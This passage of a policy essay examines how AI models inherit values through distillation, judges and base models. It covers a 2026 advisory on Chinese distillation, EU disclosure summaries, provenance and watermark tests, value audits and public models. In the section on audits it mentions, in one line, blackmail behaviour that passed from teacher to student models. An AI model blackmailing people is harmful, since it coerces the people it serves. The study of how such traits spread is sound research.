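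### The agencies' advisory

By September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI had backed the accusation in a joint advisory (2026) on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies believed the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

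The advisory names the teacher and student models, which technical reports often don't. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They name Claude models as teachers for all six companies and GPT models for at least five.

The NSA, CISA and FBI list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before even Claude 3.7 was available. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, or given the wrong dates. Either way, the list can't show where the original R1 got its abilities.

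The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone train on its output. Moonshot needed no special permission to use it, so not every teacher in the advisory is evidence of a broken contract.

A list of teacher models also does not measure what the student models learned from them. The agencies called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's own report on V3 had stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was incomplete even apart from any distillation.

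### The House report and the replies

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November. They had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, how and why American companies were adopting Chinese models. They found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. They also found, though this is less often repeated, that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

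In their foreword to the report, the chairmen wrote that a company adopting an AI model also brings in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of the people who trained it. The House Homeland Security Committee thus presents Chinese models both as copies of American ones and as carriers of Chinese influence. Both can be true of the same model. After training on Claude's text, a large Qwen model often called itself Claude but kept its position on Taiwan. An American business that adopts a Chinese model might likewise get one that writes code with habits that came from Claude and answers political questions in ways that reflect its Chinese developers' choices.

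The committees' recommendations include penalising illicit extraction and sharing information about threats. One of the six companies, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), was already under American trade restrictions. It has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, well before the advisory, so its listing wasn't a response to this dispute.

Chinese officials have replied that distillation is standard practice, and their accusers partly agree. Anthropic called it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the three agencies also described it as legitimate and useful. The dispute is therefore about permission, deception and whether scale makes a difference. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting on Anthropic's accusation for *Fortune*, placed it in a long debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins".

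Chinese developers credit their own engineering. In the account of R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such answers in the last stage of pretraining. The denial doesn't cover every stage of training or any later model. Within those limits it is plausible, because any developer that collects recent web pages will collect chatbot text.

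The strongest claims on both sides are hard to believe. A company that only copied answers would have had trouble producing DeepSeek's training methods, which other labs have since adopted, and developers would probably not have collected millions of Claude's answers if they had found them useless. How much the answers contributed remains unknown, and only people at the accused companies could find out.

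### Technical measures

Providers can also make distillation harder without going to court, for example by withholding the outputs most useful for training a student model. A provider that doesn't release full token probabilities rules out white-box distillation. OpenAI went further in September 2024, when it released its o1 model and hid the model's full written reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Student models could still be trained on summaries and final answers, but users and outside researchers could not check the full reasoning.

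Anthropic lists four other responses, none of which is a lawsuit: detecting suspicious patterns of use, sharing information with other companies and the authorities, checking certain kinds of accounts more strictly, and developing ways to make answers less useful for illicit distillation.

Detection is difficult because distillation can look like ordinary heavy use. In a hypothetical case, a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. Its detector flags 90% of the distillers and 1% of everyone else, which comes to 900 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to distillers. Anthropic says it combines evidence from many accounts, which can raise that share a good deal. But the example shows why a provider should be careful in how it treats accounts it only suspects.

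The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect unauthorised distillation, so that distillers gain less from them. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling might get worse answers without knowing it. The altered answers may also end up in public collections, and developers who had nothing to do with the original request may train models on them.

Altering answers would also make a provider's power over other models much more deliberate, because the provider would decide what the students get wrong. The agencies propose this only to make copying less useful, and there is no sign that they want companies to plant political opinions. But the experiments on subliminal learning and phantom transfer suggest that a student's developer could have trouble finding such a change by reading the answers.

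A watermark would be less intrusive. In one common design, the provider uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary in half at each position, then makes its model slightly favour one half, the "green" tokens. A student that trains on enough of this text may pick up the same slight preference. To test for it, the provider takes n tokens of the student's writing, counts the green ones, g, and calculates

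z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Without the watermark, about half the tokens should be green and z should be close to zero. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, z is 200 / 50 = 4. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 3 times in 100,000, assuming the tokens are independent.

A positive watermark test would show only that the student model had learned from watermarked text, not who put that text in its training data. The student's developer might have bought the answers secretly or collected them from the open web, much as a model can pick up the name Claude in pretraining. A distiller could also weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers.

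### What the restrictions do to concentration

A ban on using a dominant model to train rivals could limit how far its traits spread, but the direct evidence for this is weak. If the agencies are right, all six Chinese companies distilled Claude despite Anthropic's ban, and the research teams in the Reuters review used OpenAI's models openly and published papers about it. The bans may still have reduced distillation, since nobody knows how many more developers would have used Claude or GPT if the terms had allowed it.

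MiniMax's conduct suggests that a popular teacher model's influence can spread quickly even when its maker objects. According to Anthropic, when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Any change Anthropic had made to Claude's manner or values would have begun to reach MiniMax's training data by the next day.

The bans might also push developers who obey them toward teacher models with permissive terms. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. The Allen Institute took much of Olmo 3's reasoning data from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both of which permit such use, and Ma and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b. But these models were also free and capable, and they showed their reasoning, so developers might have chosen them anyway. A better test would be to count the public training sets that used Llama's answers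 before and after Meta changed its terms in July 2024, and compare the trend with that for models whose terms didn't change.

If developers do switch, concentration could rise or fall. In the earlier market of 100 students, teacher A supplied 60, B 25 and C 15, or about 2.2 effective teachers. Suppose A bans such training and B is the most convenient permissive model. If half of A's students move to B, the shares become 30%, 55% and 15%, the index falls slightly to 0.415 and there are about 2.4 effective teachers. If every developer obeys the ban and moves to B, B has 85% and there are only about 1.3 effective teachers, so B is more dominant than A was. If B had itself learned from A, A's traits would still reach many of the same students.

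American restrictions could increase the influence of Chinese models. A university that follows OpenAI's terms may well train its model on Qwen's answers instead, and the model may then pick up Qwen's treatment of Tiananmen Square unless the university tests for this. American open-weight models such as gpt-oss are another option, but the House committees concluded that the United States lacks a competitive alternative at the price and performance customers want.

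The terms may also reserve the best teacher models for large companies. Anthropic can approve a customer's training project, and SpaceXSI can allow one in an order form, but a large business is better placed to negotiate permission than a student group. The leading labs can also distil their own models without asking anyone. This is an inference from the wording of the terms, because it is not public how often providers grant permission or to whom.

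The burden also falls more heavily on developers who are open about their work. Anyone can read which models wrote the data for Alpaca or Olmo 3, so a provider that wanted to enforce its terms would find open developers first. A company that keeps its data secret can ignore a ban with little risk of discovery.

Smaller developers can currently avoid this problem because several capable teacher models have permissive licences, but this option may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, weights already downloaded would remain usable but gradually fall behind, and the newest teachers would be available mainly to the companies that made them.

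## Governance options and what each would change

Developers can choose a reference model carefully only if they know which models shaped it. Most other remedies therefore depend on disclosure, which lawmakers have so far addressed more than the rest.

### Naming teachers, judges and base models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In the section on synthetic data, they must name the general-purpose models on the market whose output they used for training. The section expressly covers distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, so it applies to both teacher models and LLM judges. For models that aren't on the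 market, including the company's own, a description is enough. A company that modified an existing model must also name that model.

The template covers the other two roles less well. A reward model's score is arguably AI output, but few reward models are general-purpose products, so companies would rarely have to name one. The template omits the KL anchor, although readers can often infer it from the name of the base model.

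Two exceptions let companies leave some teachers and judges unnamed. Companies don't have to report models that they used only to clean or enrich data, which could include a judge that threw out weak answers before instruction tuning. They also report public datasets separately, and must name one only if it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets they used for that type of content. For a company that trained on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens. UltraFeedback's 256,000 answers, scored by GPT-4, would come to about a quarter of a billion tokens even at 1,000 tokens per answer, so the company could train on GPT-4's judgments without naming UltraFeedback or GPT-4.

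The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a more detailed documentation form, which covers how companies annotated their data and which models and methods generated their synthetic data. Companies give this information to regulators on request, but the public doesn't see it.

The published summaries differ widely. NVIDIA's August 2026 summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models gives the fullest list of teachers of any large company compared here, though NVIDIA hasn't signed the Code. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names three of OpenAI's own models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5.

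| Summary | Models named as sources of synthetic data | What remains unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | 66 entries for outside models, and 11 in-house teachers | Which teacher taught which model, and how much |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | "Specialized internal and third-party models" |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | The Gemini 3 family | Internal models that Google "may" use |
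| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | None, only types such as "large language models" | Every model |

DeepSeek discloses even less. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) names no teacher and attributes its question-and-answer data to its research team, though it describes more than ten specialist teachers in its technical report.

On its face, Anthropic's answer doesn't contain the names the template requires. OpenAI's leaves out third-party models that it would have to name if they were on the market. The EU's AI Office decides whether either company has broken the law. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

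Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have been grading the summaries. They have found 80 so far and identified 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it (*GPAI Training Transparency*). The lab scored the section on synthetic data for transparency, giving 51% to Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 93% to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5*, 2026), though it noted that OpenAI's list of models might be incomplete.

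The overall grades are a poor guide to how much a company discloses about teacher models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) bases the grades on 242 metrics, only 28 of which concern synthetic and other data. NVIDIA therefore received only a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, despite its long list of teacher models.

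The template doesn't require companies to publish quantities, prompts or recipes, which weakens their objection that their choice of training data is a trade secret. NVIDIA evidently thought it could publish 66 names without seriously harming its business. The effort of filling in a form can't be the main obstacle either, since several of the best grades went to small open developers such as the French company Pleias. A harder problem is that naming a model can expose a company to a lawsuit. NVIDIA's list includes Gemini 3, whose ordinary terms forbid using it to develop competing models. NVIDIA may well have had permission, but the template doesn't cover permissions.

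A list of names also doesn't show how concentrated influence is. Alibaba accounts for 24 of NVIDIA's 66 entries and DeepSeek for ten. Weighting every entry equally gives about 5.3 effective teachers, counted by developer, but it counts a model that wrote ten examples as much as one that wrote ten million. The 11 in-house teachers don't add independent influence, because NVIDIA trained them on the same broad pool of data as the rest. Publishing a broad range for each teacher's share of the examples would help a good deal and reveal little about the training recipe.

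California's disclosure law is looser. It lists 12 categories of information, including synthetic data, but according to PYMNTS it doesn't define how much detail is enough. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets made with "synthetic distilled data", which discloses the use of distillation without naming the teacher model.

Voluntary openness may not make up for weak enforcement. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score on the university's transparency index fell to 40 out of 100 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 32 to DeepSeek and 26 to Alibaba, which together supplied more than half of the entries on NVIDIA's list. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet the Dublin researchers couldn't find EU summaries for several of its Granite models.

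### Lineage records and provenance tests

A lineage record would list every model that influenced a new one, with its exact version, its role, and the number of answers or comparisons it supplied. It could cover all four roles and, for the anchor, include the checkpoint and the value of β. Developers would have to keep the records, and hosting platforms could require them before publishing a model. Hugging Face already lets uploaders specify a model's base model. The AI Accountability Lab has proposed that EU summaries link to the base model's summary or explain why there isn't one.

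Such a record is easy to keep during training but hard to reconstruct later, as Hong and colleagues found when they traced models' dependencies by hand. Voluntary records are also patchy. One analysis cited by Blankvoort and colleagues found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card.

Developers can also falsify their records, but outsiders can check fairly well which base model a developer used if both models' weights are public. A fine-tuned model's weights still resemble its base model's, while models trained from separate random starting points have unrelated weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to test all 210 pairings of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

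Without access to the weights, errors in identifying a model's parent are more common. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, checked whether a model chose the same next tokens as its suspected parent more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, they found 80–90% of the real links, but 5–10% of the links they reported were false. That is accurate enough to start an investigation but not to fine anyone. Most of the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

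Teachers are harder to identify than base models, because a student can copy text from a teacher with completely different weights. Chen and Du's test did well in its first trial, at a significance level of 0.02. But suppose a regulator compares one innocent model with 50 possible teachers at that level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

To keep the overall risk at about 2%, the regulator would need a threshold of 0.02 / 50, or 0.0004, for each teacher, and would then miss more real cases. Judges and reward models would be even harder to trace, because the student may not have learned from any of their text. Regulators would have to rely mostly on records for both.

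### Testing values before and after training

A developer can test a teacher model's values without knowing its history. In a value audit, the auditor would ask a possible teacher, and later its student, about subjects such as politics, religion and risk. The same approach works for a judge or a base model, and an auditor can test a reward model by having it score prepared answers. Developers could run these audits themselves, or a public body could audit popular teachers once and publish the results.

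The audit has to be large enough to find small effects. In the survey experiment, choosing the opposite teacher changed a student's leaning by about 4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two models, at the usual 5% significance level, each model must answer about

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

questions, where p is the share of answers on one side. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.04, n is 2,450. A test with 200 questions would usually miss such a shift. A larger test is affordable, though. At Lambert's price of under a cent per judgment, having a judge grade 4,900 answers would cost less than $50, plus the cost of generating them. Asking both models the same questions can also reduce the number needed.

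Auditors find only the problems they think to look for. The owl preference that survived ten generations of training showed up in the last students' answers only when researchers used a particular system prompt. Google DeepMind had to guess which prompts were passing on blackmail behavior. Developers can partly address this by training two small students on the same prompts but with different teachers' answers, then looking for unexpected differences between the students. This comparison would miss a fault that both teachers share. The LLM judge that grades the audit also has biases, so people need to check some of its grades.

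An auditor could report that one teacher model favours a certain side more than another does, without setting a pass mark, and leave the developer to decide what to do about it. This would address the objection, which some people will raise, that an auditor has no business deciding which opinions a model should hold.

### Public models as teachers

Governments can pay for teacher models that anyone may use and inspect. Apertus, a Swiss model from two public universities and the national supercomputing centre, comes with open weights, training data and code. Its first version has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness in the Dublin tracker. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs has published PLLuM, whose base version has a B+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. In the United States, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million in 2025 to the Allen Institute, which makes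 the Olmo models, and NVIDIA added $77 million.

Developers can use public models as teachers, judges or base models, or build reward models from them. Because anyone can run the weights, developers can also train a student model on the teacher's full output probabilities.

A serious objection to public models is that developers may ignore them if they are weaker than the best commercial ones. But developers could use a public teacher just for the subjects where values matter most, and it would only need to be reliable on those. In the experiment on Chinese censorship, a few hundred answers from a more honest model greatly reduced the student's denials. A public teacher could write answers like these while a stronger model taught mathematics.

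Public money also doesn't guarantee independence. Olmo 3 relied on Chinese teacher models and an OpenAI model as a judge, though its openness lets other developers see this and replace those parts. And if most developers adopted a single state-funded teacher, the government that paid for it would gain the kind of power that people worry about companies having. Several public models built from different sources would reduce this risk but cost more.

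### Limiting bans on training rivals

Lawmakers and competition authorities could also restrict the clauses that stop customers from training competing models. This would affect teachers and judges that developers access through a paid interface, but would do little for anchors, because developers need to run those themselves.

Martens (2025), of the think tank Bruegel, describes how small models can learn from reasoning data extracted from large teacher models, which shifts costs from pretraining to cheaper fine-tuning. If that is right, the bans matter more to newcomers than to companies that can already afford their own large teachers.

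European law has a partial precedent. The EU's Software Directive lets a person with the right to use a program observe, study and test how it works, and voids contract terms that forbid this. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court applied the rule to a company that studied a licensed program to write a competing one. An AI provider would reply that a customer who sends questions to a model has no copy of it, and that collecting millions of answers is different from studying how a program functions. The EU's rules on dominant companies are probably no easier to use, because a newcomer generally has to show that it can't do without the product, which is hard to show when permissively licensed models such as gpt-oss are available.

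A general right to distil could also make the dominant teacher model even more dominant. If a ban deters half of the developers who would otherwise train on a popular model, lifting it might lead them to do so, and their models would pick up whatever traits the teacher passes on. The right would also give providers less reason to invest. A narrower exemption for public bodies, researchers and small sets of corrective answers would avoid most of these problems, but legislators would have to define "small", and providers would need a way to catch large distillers posing as researchers.

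### Asking the public

All of these options leave open whose values a model should have. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried asking the public. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, income and other respects, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

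The votes revealed two groups with different opinions, so a simple majority could have favoured the larger one. The researchers used a measure that multiplies the rates of agreement in the two groups:

consensus = (agreement in group 1) × (agreement in group 2)

Each statement's score is its support in one group multiplied by its support in the other, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.18, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36. Statements with broad support became principles for training. About half of the ideas in the public's principles matched Anthropic's own, and the public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

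Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age, disability and religion. The two models had similar political leanings.

Public input of this kind changes the judge's instructions and, through its verdicts, the reward model trained on them. It doesn't change the base model. The researchers also decided whom to invite, which statements to remove and how to turn the rest into principles, which a language model then applied. Some of this is unavoidable, but organisers can publish the votes and each change they make so that participants can object. People outside the United States had no say, although many of them use Claude.

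Agreement may also be the wrong aim. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect a society's differences. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular perspective when a user asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

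Ordinary preference training tends to work against the third. Suppose 60% of a population prefers answer A and 40% prefers B, and the KL anchor already gives the answers in those proportions. A reward model trained on the population's choices learns a lead of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, for A. At β = 1, the fully trained model gives A in

(0.6 × 1.5) / (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4) ≈ 69%

of cases. At β = 3, which in the notation used here triples the reward's weight and so weakens the anchor, the share is 84%. The minority's answer becomes rarer even though every rater was heard and the anchor was perfectly representative. Sorensen and colleagues found signs of this in real models, whose answers matched human survey responses less closely after alignment training than before it.

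A developer has to decide which kind of pluralism it wants before it collects any votes. A model could present several positions, which seems sensible for a question about abortion, or it could give each answer in proportion to its popularity, which doesn't seem sensible when the question is whether a massacre happened.

### Written values and learned ones

Some companies publish the values they intend their models to have. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. These documents can guide teacher models, judge models and the people who write training data. They cost little to publish, and anyone can criticise them.

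A person who disagrees with a written rule can quote it, propose different wording, demand a reason from the company that wrote it, and compare versions when the company changes it. None of this works for an inherited disposition. Reward models built on Gemma prefer "love" to "freedom" more than those built on Llama do, but there is no sentence to amend and perhaps nobody who decided it. Critics first have to discover and measure the preference, and the developer can truthfully reply that it never chose it. Holding an authority to proper procedures is a large part of what makes its power legitimate in Lazar's sense, and people can do that only if they can tell that somebody made a decision.

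A document describes what a company intended, but training may produce something else. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to generate training data and rank possible answers, so the next model may learn an existing model's misreadings along with the intended rules.

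Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models against the companies' written rules in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted and gave them to 12 leading models. In over 70,000 cases, the models behaved very differently. OpenAI's models broke the company's Model Spec much more often in these cases than in others. The three models that checked the answers for violations agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many of their disagreements were apparently about what the rules meant.

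These documents are more than public relations, because Zhang and colleagues couldn't have counted violations without a published standard. They are most useful when someone tests the model against them, and they would be more useful if companies also named the models that apply them during training.

### A small public-sector lab

Suppose a public employment service in an EU country has five engineers and wants a chatbot that explains benefit rules. The engineers choose the 8-billion-parameter Apertus as the base model and freeze a fine-tuned copy as the KL anchor, which the student model is penalized for diverging from during training. They also need a teacher model to write 20,000 example answers and a judge model to compare the student's answers.

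The EU's summary rule would almost certainly not apply to this lab. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation that modifies someone else's model generally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the original's computing power. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Apertus trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

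and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Training three times on 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning would add to this but wouldn't come close to closing the gap. A rule meant to expose distillation therefore misses most small students, including one that gives official advice to the public.

The table shows what the lab would have to do if each option became binding for public bodies.

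| Option | What the lab would record | What the lab would test |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The names of the base model, teacher, judge and any reward model | Nothing |
| Lineage record | Exact versions, amounts of data, the anchor's checkpoint and β | Whether the record matches the files it used |
| Value audit | The questions, results and grading instructions | Each possible teacher beforehand, and the student afterwards |
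| Public teacher | Its reasons for choosing any other teacher | Whether the public model knows enough about benefits |
| Exemption from training bans | The purpose and number of answers bought from a closed model | Whether it stayed within the exemption |
| Public input and written values | Who took part, and how their views became rules | Whether the finished chatbot follows the rules |

The lab considers using gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-32B as its teacher, both of which have permissive licences. It can learn little from EU summaries about which models taught these two. The Dublin tracker lists the summary for gpt-oss as missing, and Alibaba released Qwen3 before August 2025, so its summary isn't due until August 2027. An audit is therefore the lab's best source of information. The lab asks each model 2,450 questions on subjects such as unemployment, trade unions and migrants' rights to benefits,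 then trains a small trial student on each model's answers to the same 1,000 prompts.

Suppose gpt-oss gives clearer explanations but often adds that claimants should try harder to find work. The lab can still use it for most of the training data and have the service's own staff write the answers to the 600 prompts where this is most likely to matter, which make up 3% of the data. At 20 minutes each, those answers would take 200 hours of staff time. This is the largest cost in the project, but it lets staff decide how the model is taught to answer on the service's most sensitive subjects.

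The lab takes its judge from a third model family, such as Mistral's, to avoid the most obvious favouritism toward the teacher's style. A panel of judges from different families would dilute the favouritism that remains. To check the judge, caseworkers compare 400 pairs of answers. If the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. The lab then looks at the pairs where they disagree, because a judge that makes random errors is much less of a problem than one that always picks the sterner answer. It repeats the audit on the finished chatbot, using the system prompt that the public version will have.
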